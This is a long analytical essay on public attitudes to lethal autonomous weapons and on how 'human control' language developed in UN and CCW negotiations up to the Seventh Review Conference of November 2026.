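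Depending on the question, a newspaper could correctly report either that more Americans oppose the weapons than support them or that a majority is in favour. A bare question leaves each respondent to imagine a situation. Those who gave different answers presumably imagined one in which no rival had the weapons, so they weren't being inconsistent. Other surveys, including a 2018 poll cited in *Adopting AI* (2023), have found gaps of a similar size.

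| Survey of Americans | Support with the less favourable wording | Support with the more favourable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz, 2015 | 41% if the weapons are for attack and no more effective | 61% if they protect US troops and are more effective |
| Poll cited in *Adopting AI*, 2018 | 30% for developing AI for warfare | 45% if adversaries develop it |
| Gallup, 2025 | 39% for developing autonomous weapons | 53% if other nations develop them first |

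Every scenario in the table makes the weapons more attractive. A scenario in which an autonomous weapon had just destroyed a school bus would probably reduce support below the figures in the middle column.

Some people hold the same view whatever the scenario. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that how firmly people hold their attitudes depends on the strength of their moral conviction and on whether they object to something inherent in the weapons or to the likely results. Evidence that a weapon rarely misses could persuade someone who opposes it for fear that it will kill the wrong people, but it gives someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill no reason to reconsider. Both give the same answer when a poll question describes no scenario, so the 48 per cent in Gallup's poll includes both firm opponents and people whom evidence could persuade.

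### Fear of AI and support for the weapons

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, but respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. If fear of rule by machines explained opposition to autonomous weapons, the people most worried about AI should also be the most opposed to these weapons.

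Jungherr and colleagues expected something like this in their nine countries but found the reverse. They measured worry with four statements about job losses, loss of control over people's lives, the manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. People who agreed more strongly with these statements were slightly more supportive of military AI, even of the system that kills without human intervention. The figures below are standardised coefficients for that system. They put the attitudes on a common scale, so readers can compare how closely each is associated with support.

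| Attitude | Link with support for the fully autonomous system |
|---|---|
| Believing that AI benefits society | +0.74 |
| Believing that AI is risky | +0.19 |
| Objecting in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions | −0.17 |

The principled objection hardly mattered for the six military uses taken together (its coefficient was −0.02). It mattered only for uses in which a machine did the killing, so people who hold it seem to object to that specifically rather than to military AI in general. But it mattered much less than a person's general opinion of AI, which most people have formed from chatbots and other everyday software.

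Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people who consider AI powerful and dangerous may want their own army to have it before an enemy does. High risk scores may instead reflect a belief that AI is important. Some respondents may also choose high numbers on every scale, which would make many unrelated attitudes appear correlated. The survey took place at a single time and can't distinguish between these explanations. Its measure of risk also combines fear of extinction with fear of unemployment, which might have different effects. The survey does show that people who worry about AI don't necessarily oppose military AI, and in an arms race their worry might lead them to support it.

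The surveys therefore suggest that fear plays a limited role in public opposition. People say that a machine deciding to kill frightens them, but their reasons mostly reflect the fear of automated war, such as mistakes a human would have avoided and deaths for which no one is held responsible. The evidence that films cause opposition is limited to devoted fans, and there is no good evidence that the name "killer robots" causes it.

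The evidence for those conclusions is much stronger for the United States in the 2010s than for other countries or for today. The tests of the label and of the film reminder involved only Americans, before millions of people began talking to AI systems every day. Someone who reads "killer robot" in 2026 may think of a chatbot that ignored its instructions, and that may not affect her in the same way as remembering a metal skeleton from a film.

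Researchers at Cologne and Harvard have planned an experiment that could also answer Horowitz's complaint about people who simply dislike weapons. For *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, they plan to ask roughly 1,500 American adults about either autonomous weapons or AI judges. If people object equally to both, they are probably troubled by the delegation of a grave decision and not by the weapon. Opinion may change, because most people have heard little about how armies already use AI. A YouGov survey for the Institute for Global Affairs, reported in Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026), found that only 8 per cent of Americans had heard "a lot" about its use in the war with Iran.

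## How "human control" entered the negotiating texts

In April 2013, the month the campaign against killer robots began, Article 36 published a short paper on British policy. A few weeks earlier, a minister had told the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. Article 36 asked what that meant, because a government could claim to control any weapon one of its soldiers had switched on. It urged Britain to promise "meaningful human control" over individual attacks and to explain what such control required.

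The idea of human control shifted the debate from the machine to the person using it. A ban on fully autonomous weapons requires defining them, and some governments later chose definitions so narrow that no existing weapon met them. A rule about human control applies to a radar-seeking munition as much as to a robot soldier.

Article 36 started from two points that it expected most people to accept: a machine should not use force without any human control, and a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts him to, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. It used the word "meaningful" to exclude the second case.

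In 2016 Article 36 listed what it thought the phrase required. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users need accurate information about the result they want, the weapon and the place where they will use it. They must make a timely judgement and be able to intervene in time, and someone must be accountable. A crew could probably meet these conditions if it sent a radar-hunting munition into a small area for ten minutes after scouts had found no civilians there. It could not meet them if the munition searched a province for six hours, because by the end nobody would know what was next to the radar.

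The phrase "individual attacks" was hard to define because an attack may be one strike or an operation with dozens of them. If a commander may treat 50 munitions searching a valley all afternoon as a single attack, his decision at noon covers everything they hit before dark.

### Control, judgment or interaction

Governments began using the phrase at the first CCW expert meeting in May 2014. According to the chair's report, several delegations thought it could help them discuss autonomy, while others wanted to study it further.

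The United States preferred the word "judgment", which its own Directive 3000.09 uses. In a working paper of August 2018, it argued that an operator can control every function of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment if he reflexively approves each strike the weapon recommends. It also argued that automation could help weapons do what their commanders intended. Article 36 had used nearly the same example of a reflexive operator to argue for the word "control", so both sides agreed that such approval was inadequate. They disagreed about when a person has to think. Article 36 wanted a person to think about every attack, whereas a commander can exercise an "appropriate" level of judgment once, before launch.

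The CCW's Fifth Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in December 2016. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* explains that the group, despite its name, is open to all the convention's parties, other states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations. In his summary of the 2018 talks, the chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, set out rival terms that delegates could form by combining an adjective such as "meaningful", "appropriate" or "sufficient" with a noun such as "control", "judgment", "supervision" or "involvement".

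Eighty-eight states met in the last week of August 2018, and their discussion focused on keeping human control over the use of force. According to UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*, they approved a report at 1.15 a.m. on what had become a sixth day of talks, and its only recommendation was to keep exploring options.

That report did contain ten possible guiding principles, and the group added an eleventh in 2019. Under these principles humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The eleventh deals with "human-machine interaction", which can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. The word "control" appears only in a reference to a "chain of human command and control", which every army already has. States also agreed not to anthropomorphise the technology when making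 policy about it. The official vocabulary therefore left out both the idea of a robot with a will of its own and the campaign's main demand.

Many governments went to the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021 hoping for a mandate to negotiate. The United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead, and Russia and India also opposed a treaty. The conference could agree only on ten more days of meetings in 2022, in which the GGE was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Russia objected to the agenda at the first session in March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, and the group held the last three days of that session informally. It adopted its agenda only on 25 July, at the start of the second session (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2022).

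### The votes in New York

In 2023 Austria took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no single government can block a decision. A draft resolution goes to the First Committee and then, usually in December, to the full Assembly. The figures in the table are votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | What the resolution asked for | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
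| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | Completion of the GGE's text "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | Negotiations on rules | 163–5–9 | Normally votes in December |

The requests became more demanding each year. Within two years, the UN General Assembly went from requesting a report to mentioning "future negotiations", and a year later the First Committee called for negotiations outright. Sponsors of such resolutions often have to weaken them to keep their majorities, but support for these hardly changed.

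Which states opposed the resolution changed more than how many did. The United States voted for it in 2023 and against it in 2025 and 2026. India voted against it in 2023 but was not among the five opponents in 2026. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*, which quotes a French analyst on China's "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

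The first of these resolutions avoided the dispute over "control" and "judgment" by asking governments for their views on "the role of humans in the use of force", so supporters of either term could vote for it. The resolutions' large majorities are good evidence that most governments want the subject dealt with, but they don't show which standard those governments would accept.

### The rolling text

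In November 2023 the parties to the CCW gave the GGE three years to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW High Contracting Parties, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines, so states could discuss possible rules without accepting that they would ever be bound by them.

Robert in den Bosch, the group's chair, turned governments' proposals into a single draft in 2024 and revised it from session to session. This rolling text used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the American term "judgement" with the campaign's term "control" and replaced the adjectives each side had used. How much a person must know and do would depend on the circumstances. For example, a navy might let a munition search for warships on the open sea without an operator watching,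 while an army in a town would need somebody who could see the street and call off the attack.

The phrase's position in the draft also mattered. It was originally in a part about existing humanitarian law. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the chair had moved it to a part about obligations specific to autonomous weapons. A state that wants new law could welcome the move because it suggested that autonomous weapons need their own rule. But the move also weakened the argument, made by Peter Asaro among others, that the law already requires a person to decide.

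Acheson, who works for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes a consultation with observers that month. A few wanted the chair to specify that people must keep control of a weapon's critical functions, meaning the selection of targets and the attack itself. Without those words, a general who carefully controlled a weapon's purchase, testing and maintenance might claim to comply. One participant wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow such control. Others objected to a clause that would let armies keep prohibited weapons for training and developing countermeasures. The chair had taken the clause from the treaty against cluster munitions but left out the treaty's requirements that states report what they have kept.

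Even so, the draft gained support. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 states, called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, still thought the group might fail to reach consensus, because governments disagreed about what counted as an autonomous weapon and how to ensure human control. According to WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text rose from over 40 to over 70 during the March 2026 session, after a group of African countries joined.

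Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) told the group that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. By August the campaign was worried that the talks had narrowed. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) urges states to negotiate on the basis of the draft, but warns that the concentration on compliance with international law risks "downplaying" the wider importance of human control. Supporting the draft was a serious concession for a movement that had argued from dignity, because if control matters only for helping armies obey the law, a machine that could obey the law unaided would not need it.

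UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the last session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

### What the parties agreed on 4 September 2026

When the last session opened on 31 August, paragraph 36 of the draft described what control and judgment involve. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the lawyer Bonnie Docherty summarised the paragraph's main components. A responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon, so that a human could assess whether its use was lawful and ethical. Limits would apply to an operation's scale, duration and area, the types of target and the number of engagements. Only a human could change the weapon's targets and mission parameters, and users could deactivate it. This was close to what Article 36 had asked for ten years earlier, but without the word "meaningful".

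Docherty had one request about grammar. She wanted the word "human" attached to both "control" and "judgment".

On 3 September the chair circulated a revision that deleted a paragraph dealing, among other things, with the manufacture of weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, he told delegates that some delegations refused to accept "shall" because it is treaty language, but "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have. He therefore removed the whole paragraph and left the matter for possible negotiations later. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum it could accept and warned against diluting it further.

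The delegates settled the paragraphs on control and judgment in informal sessions. They adopted their report late the next day, after the chair announced he would stop the clock. The following week he told the parties that the report contained a description of autonomous weapons, prohibitions, measures on risk reduction and accountability, and a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. The American and Turkish delegates also used the expression "control and human judgment". This was not what Docherty had wanted, since "human" modified only "judgment", the noun the United States had favoured since 2012. Neither "meaningful" nor "context-appropriate" appears in these descriptions.

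It is hard to say how much the absence of "human" before "control" matters. Nobody at the talks suggested that a machine could exercise the control. But a lawyer defending a largely unsupervised weapon could now argue that a boundary programmed into its software is a form of control, and that the commander's decision at launch is the human judgment.

A week later, states also spoke openly about what they had lost. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the lack of guidance on applying human judgment and control in practice. France listed missing elements, including limits on a system's ability to modify its own mission parameters.

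That last item was the clause closest to the fear that weapons will escape command. It seems to have survived until the final hours, since Turkey was still recording its understanding of the paragraph on mission parameters on the afternoon of 4 September. According to France, the adopted report did not include the limit. On a related problem, the United States said the group had needed more time to decide when and how states should review modified systems.

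### One text, several readings

The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted on 5 September that the agreed text was not yet public. This may explain why World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* wrongly reported that the 128 countries had affirmed the need for "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch wrote that the report affirmed "human control and judgment", the word order it had asked for. Italy's delegate spoke of judgment and control that people may exercise "directly or indirectly".

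Governments also differed over the substance. According to the United Nations transcript of that day, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. At the preparatory meeting for the review conference, Austria and Russia both insisted on human control. Austria concluded that states needed common rules to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", while Russia concluded that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control.

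The table compares the main phrases. Its last two columns give likely readings, because governments have never agreed on an exact meaning for any of them.

| Phrase | Who backs it | What it would allow | What it would forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Article 36, Stop Killer Robots and many governments | A short search for radars in an area that the crew knows well | A long search in an area the crew knows little about, or approval by reflex |
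| Appropriate levels of human judgment | United States | An unsupervised attack, if the commander considered it carefully before launch | Launching a weapon that may not do what its commander intends |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | The GGE's chair, in a draft that over 70 states supported as a basis for negotiations | An unsupervised attack on warships far from civilians | The same kind of attack in a town |
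| Control and human judgment | All parties to the CCW, in the September 2026 report | On Turkey's reading, whatever existing law allows | Use of weapons that cannot comply with existing law |
| Human control in a form that each state chooses | Russia | Whatever a government considers to be enough control | Nothing beyond what existing law forbids |

Human control gave supporters and opponents of a ban something to discuss. In 2013 the campaign wanted to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, and a government that planned to build them, or denied that they existed, could do little but reject the proposal. Almost every government could say that it favoured human control, and then had to answer questions about targets, areas and time limits. The GGE would probably not have agreed on a text about a ban, but it did agree on one about control, which describes the weapons and the role of people in using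 them in more detail than the 2019 principles.

The price was that a government could accept the phrase, as Russia did, without changing anything about its weapons.

Vague terms are common in the law of war and can be useful. No treaty puts a number on the "excessive" harm that the rule of proportionality forbids, but courts, military lawyers and manuals have partly clarified what the word means. They could do the same for "control". But unlike the September report, the rule of proportionality is binding on states, so a commander may have to defend his interpretation of it before a judge. Until a treaty or a court defines "control", each government can keep using its own definition.

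The phrase is also ambiguous between the two fears. Someone thinking of *The Terminator* will take a loss of human control to mean a machine that stops obeying. Article 36 was worried about a machine that obeys a soldier who doesn't know what he is approving. The negotiating texts are almost entirely about this second problem, so their vocabulary came from the fear of automated war. But a person who mainly feared a robot uprising could read the same words in a newspaper and think that diplomats were addressing that fear.

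### The review conference of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the Seventh Review Conference endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how to continue. Most of the argument in the following weeks was about whether the next mandate would contain the word "negotiate".

Press reports differ on where governments stood, but many had stated their positions at the preparatory meeting in September. South Africa, Switzerland, Austria and Panama asked for negotiations. Panama doubted that more discussions would be worth the cost, and proposed cutting them to five days a year if states could agree on nothing better. France could accept negotiations but was also willing to work on another mandate. Britain wanted a new mandate that built on the report, but did not say what kind. Japan and South Korea stressed that the work should stay in the CCW, with the main military powers taking part.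 India wanted more time for deliberation, and wanted governments to tell each other how they were applying the agreed elements at home. It also warned against stigmatising new technology.

The United States said that any instrument would almost certainly need a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions. More expert work could improve a text on such a technical subject, but it would also postpone any decision about whether the text should be binding. The Straits Times reported that by November Washington was proposing a five-year process to develop a non-binding instrument. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising a *Guardian* report.

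The conference opened on Monday 16 November and stopped before noon because Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, take part in the debate. The parties could not adopt an agenda until they settled this. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, sent the delegates into informal consultations, and six hours later he was still looking for a way out of what he called a "procedural impasse". Russia's representative promised him "full, positive and constructive support". Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid hearing criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. That may be so, but Russia had also held up the GGE's agenda in 2022, and it benefits from delay because it opposes any new rules.

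Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings during the week, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*, which draws on news agency reports. By Friday the delegates had a draft that asked them to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures" but did not mention binding law. Russia repeatedly objected and proposed small amendments that day, according to the Reuters report *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026). American and Russian delegates gathered around Thöni as the 6 p.m. deadline approached. Brazil had co-sponsored the proposal for negotiations, but its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, was by then urging compromise, saying that leaving with nothing "would be terrible for the world".

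The UN talks ended at about 4.45 on Saturday morning. Thöni told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives the replacement as "develop", while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* and the *Guardian* give it as "elaborate". Under the mandate, the GGE has two years to elaborate an instrument by consensus. It will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol, Anews reported.

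Reactions were as divided as the readings of "control" had been. Thöni said the parties had agreed to start developing an international instrument, and both he and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". Nakamitsu added that a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered-down, and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, as it had in 2021. Bot Mutiny, following the *Guardian*, ran a headline that the talks had collapsed. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

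The optimists' reading of "elaborate" is reasonable, because in UN usage elaborating an instrument can mean drafting a treaty. In 2019, on Russia's own proposal, the General Assembly created a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the resulting binding treaty in 2024. But that committee was set up to write a convention and could vote if it had to. The GGE has not settled what kind of instrument it is writing or whether it will bind anyone, and a single government can block it at every stage.

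The mandate goes further than its predecessors. In 2021 the parties told the group to elaborate "possible measures", and in 2023 to formulate "elements of an instrument". They have now asked for the instrument itself and given the group two years to produce it, where the seven countries wanted one and the United States five. The mandate changes nothing from 2023 on legal force. That question, much more than the meaning of human control, had kept states negotiating all night.

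Counts of the treaty's supporters vary because they measure different things. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries that had at some time supported a binding instrument. In October, 163 states voted for a resolution that imposed no obligations on them. About 100 backed binding rules within a short time at the conference, and 76 had said by September that they were ready to begin negotiations. The smaller figures are better evidence of how many governments would put time and political effort into a treaty.

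Governments willing to negotiate have another route inside the CCW. Under Article 8, any party may propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots puts the threshold at 65. Seventy of the 76 governments ready to negotiate were parties to the CCW, so they could in principle force such a conference over the objections of Russia and the United States. However, supporting talks in general is easier than joining talks that the main military powers oppose, and South Africa, which wants negotiations, has cautioned against moving them outside the convention. Article 8 also requires a conference to adopt new protocols in the same way as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so Russia could attend and claim a veto there too.

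## Did the image of the fully autonomous machine delay a treaty?

By November 2026, governments had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for twelve and a half years without agreeing that any new rule should be binding. Some campaigners blame part of the delay on the image of a machine wholly beyond human control. A government that has this image in mind, or finds it convenient, can define autonomous weapons so narrowly that the definition excludes everything its army owns or plans to buy. It can then condemn such weapons without giving anything up, or say that it is too early to write rules for them.

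### The British and Chinese definitions

Article 36, which had proposed "meaningful human control", made this charge against its own government. For years Britain's Ministry of Defence counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. According to Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, the ministry thought engineers might never build such a machine. The organisation warned that this definition would leave armies free to develop weapons whose computers repeatedly chose targets, as long as nobody claimed the weapons "understood" anything.

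The phrase may have come from military usage rather than films. Officers use similar words about a good subordinate, who knows what his commander wants to achieve and can act without detailed orders. But as a definition, the phrase set a standard that no weapon could meet. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, also objected that it differed from the definitions many other states used. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence concluded that the definition limited Britain's ability to take part meaningfully in the talks. The committee feared "an ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry", according to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*. Noel Sharkey, one of its witnesses, had objected to requiring that a weapon be "aware and show intention", Army Technology reported.

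Britain had a separate category, "automated", for systems that follow programmed rules and always produce a predictable outcome. A munition that searches for radars fits neither category well, because it follows rules but its crew can't predict which radar it will hit.

In a December 2016 paper, China supported a binding protocol like the one on blinding lasers. Its April 2018 paper left this out and described lethal autonomous weapons by five features. The features, quoted in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018), are lethality, the absence of human control throughout a task, no way to stop the device once it has started, killing "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets", and "evolution", meaning the device teaches itself abilities beyond what people expected. A few days later the Chinese delegation said it wanted to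 negotiate a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing or producing them. On the same day the Chinese air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms.

Kania noted that a weapon with a shutdown switch would fall outside this list. The Chinese military's own 2011 dictionary defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" much more broadly, as any weapon that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys targets.

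China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) keeps the five features but applies them only to "unacceptable" weapons, and suggests that states could ban systems with all five. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous if people can suspend them at any time, and each country would decide how to regulate its own. An old-fashioned landmine arguably has four of the five features, since it kills whoever steps on it and nobody can call it off, but the ban would not cover it because it does not learn.

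Chinese delegates have told researchers that they don't consider the list narrow, according to a journal article quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*. They thought that weapons with no human oversight might soon exist, particularly in the United States. They may have been sincere, but the list leaves out the same weapons either way.

### Three weapons under three definitions

The Red Cross definition of 2021 is broader. Enemark explains in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that, like the American definition of 2012, it covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

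A ship's gun can shoot down missiles automatically while a sailor stands by to stop it. A radar-hunting munition with no radio link can search for hours. A third weapon, which doesn't exist yet, is a swarm of drones that would accept an order such as "keep the enemy from crossing the river", plan its own attacks, and come back when headquarters recalls it.

| Weapon | Red Cross definition | Former British definition | China's five features |
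|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Covered | Not covered, because it only follows rules | Not covered, because the sailor can stop it |
| Radar-hunting munition without a radio link | Covered | Not covered, because it has no idea of its commander's purpose | Not covered, because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn |
| Future swarm that plans its own attacks | Covered | Covered | Not covered, because headquarters can recall it |

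Of these weapons, the British definition covers only the one that nobody can build, and China's covers none. A machine with all five features in China's definition might not meet the British one, because a machine that kills regardless of circumstances hardly understands what its commander intends. Under China's 2022 scheme, the munition is too selective to count as unacceptable, but it doesn't count as acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it.

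This supports the charge as far as the definitions go, but a government could have an honest reason to prefer a narrow definition. The campaign wanted to ban every fully autonomous weapon until it began asking for regulation as well as prohibition, and a ban that used the Red Cross definition could have banned the ship's gun, which few people object to. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that a weapon purely for a ship's self-defence could have almost full autonomy in an obvious battle, where complying with the law is relatively easy. Governments could accept a broad definition more easily once it no longer implied a total ban.

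### Too early for rules

A definition that no weapon met led naturally to the claim that rules were premature. In April 2018, according to Stop Killer Robots (2018), Britain, France, Israel, Russia and the United States explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law. About two dozen other countries, mostly European, saw no need for it "at this time".

The claim has some merit. People who write rules before they know how a weapon works may forbid something useful or miss the real danger. Waiting is risky too, because armies that have come to rely on a weapon are reluctant to give it up. By the end of 2026 Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, was complaining of the opposite problem, that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The American and Russian governments still didn't want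 binding rules, so the supposed absence of the weapons can't have been their only objection.

The positions of 2018 also count against the idea that narrow definitions caused the refusals. The United States had one of the broadest definitions and rejected negotiations. It had told the expert group in *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) that the group didn't need a working definition at all, since the law of war already regulated every weapon. Russia (2018) was willing to work on a definition as long as it didn't divide the weapons into "bad" and "good". China had the narrowest definition and was the only major military power to propose a ban. Under its definition, a ban would have required states to give up little, and a treaty on those terms might have come early without changing anything.

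Britain's later change of position comes close to testing whether the image delayed a treaty. The ministry showed more flexibility in 2018, as Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) noted, and then dropped the words about higher-level intent. It said instead that weapons which attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable, a change that Article 36 welcomed. Yet at the November 2026 conference Britain was still among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays the *Guardian*. Germany was too, although its governing parties had called for a ban in their coalition agreements of 2013 and 2018.

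Definitions did take up time, and the group had only ten days of meetings in 2018. According to the official summary of the April session, delegates discussed whether a "stop button" should disqualify a weapon from the definition, how much a weapon had to learn on its own, and whether any such weapons existed.

### "The robots are not taking over the world"

Amandeep Singh Gill, the expert group's first chair, felt he had to disown the image in public. At the end of its first session, on 17 November 2017, he told reporters that "the robots are not taking over the world. Humans are still in charge." He also cautioned against dramatising the issue. *Inside the United Nations’ effort to regulate autonomous killer robots* (2018) presents this as an attempt to calm the hysteria over *Slaughterbots*, which campaigners had shown at the talks that week.

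Agence France-Presse's *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks* (2017) puts Gill's remarks in a different context, as a reply to criticism that the talks were too slow. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, had said that countries had no time to waste while armies and companies put "a lot of money" into these weapons. Gill reassured the reporters about a robot takeover, which neither Wareham nor the film had predicted, and then said that it would be unwise to rush.

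Gill's remark shows that a diplomat could use the image to make impatience look like panic, but the talks may have been just as slow without it. Only 22 countries wanted a ban at that point, and he had to find a next step that the other parties would also accept.

### Why the earlier bans were easier

In 2021 Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, the German political scientists who had advised campaigners to base their case on human dignity, compared the campaign's strategy with those of earlier campaigns, mainly the ones against blinding lasers and landmines. They concluded that the campaign was having trouble because it copied methods that suited a different kind of weapon.

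Their account of the lasers shows that a futuristic image can delay a ban. When delegates at a Red Cross conference first discussed blinding lasers in the 1970s, they classed them as future weapons, which made them seem less urgent than napalm. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue again in 1986. The technology had advanced by then, and the ICRC held four expert meetings on the medical and legal questions between 1989 and 1991. It tried to persuade governments privately rather than shame them in public. Anyone could imagine going blind, and the United States dropped its opposition and adopted a policy of not using the lasers. The ban followed in 1995.

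Landmines were harder to ban, because armies had used them for generations and thought them lawful and necessary. Campaigners collected figures from field hospitals, published photographs of people who had lost limbs, and cited studies that questioned the mines' military value. When the CCW produced only weak restrictions in 1996, Canada took the issue outside the CCW, where states that wanted a ban could adopt one by a two-thirds majority. They finished the treaty in 14 months. China, India and Russia stayed away. Norway later did much the same for cluster munitions, although only 25 states had supported a declaration against them in the CCW.

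Autonomous weapons cause no characteristic wound, and autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any system, not a type of weapon. This makes it hard to stigmatise autonomous weapons as a class, and some uses of them would be lawful. In 2020 the campaign also lacked a government willing to lead as Canada and Norway had. Rosert and Sauer thought the name "killer robots" attracted the press but made the weapons sound like science fiction, which helped opponents dismiss the talks as speculation.

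They recommended asking for a duty to keep weapons under human control, which would not require a list of forbidden machines. They also believed the convention did not strictly require consensus, and wanted supporters to challenge the habit of deciding that way before taking the issue elsewhere.

They acknowledge that their comparison can show what the successful campaigns had in common but not which of those things mattered most. Events have since tested part of their advice. The negotiating text now deals with functions and human control, and support has grown from 30 states that wanted a ban in 2020 to 76 that were ready to negotiate a treaty in 2026, though one that would regulate as well as prohibit. The parties still decide by consensus and have not agreed on a treaty.

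### Consensus, military value and bad relations

In September 2026 all the parties accepted a set of elements that included a description of autonomous weapons. Eleven weeks later they could not agree to use the word "negotiate". If the fully autonomous machine of the early definitions had been the main obstacle to a treaty, the September agreement should have removed it, so by then, at least, something else was preventing a treaty.

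The test is imperfect because the parties had agreed beforehand that the elements would not commit them to a treaty, so a government could accept a broad description that it would have opposed in a binding text. Arguments about definitions could also still have wasted earlier years, when relations between the powers were better. But five countries, including the United States and Russia, were already refusing to negotiate in 2018. The group was not instructed to draft anything until November 2023, and it then agreed on a text in less than three years.

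Campaigners most often blame the consensus rule for the delay. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a supporter of a treaty, describes how the rule turned broad support for new law into a document with no settled legal status. According to RBC-Ukraine, the CCW has adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, although that leaves out a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions. But states banned blinding lasers under the same rule, and the rule doesn't explain why a government would want to stop a treaty.

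Military value does explain that. Armies had little use for a laser that blinded people, but autonomy lets a weapon keep working when the enemy jams its radio link. RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours in September amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. The requirement would have affected weapons that armies have or expect to have soon, not just the machines in films.

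But military interest doesn't always lead states to refuse negotiations. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025), 46 states had called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations by November 2025, including some that had declared an interest in having autonomous weapons. A country that expects to buy such weapons may still want limits on its neighbours' weapons. Most of the governments that refuse seem to expect to gain more from their own weapons than from limits on everyone else's.

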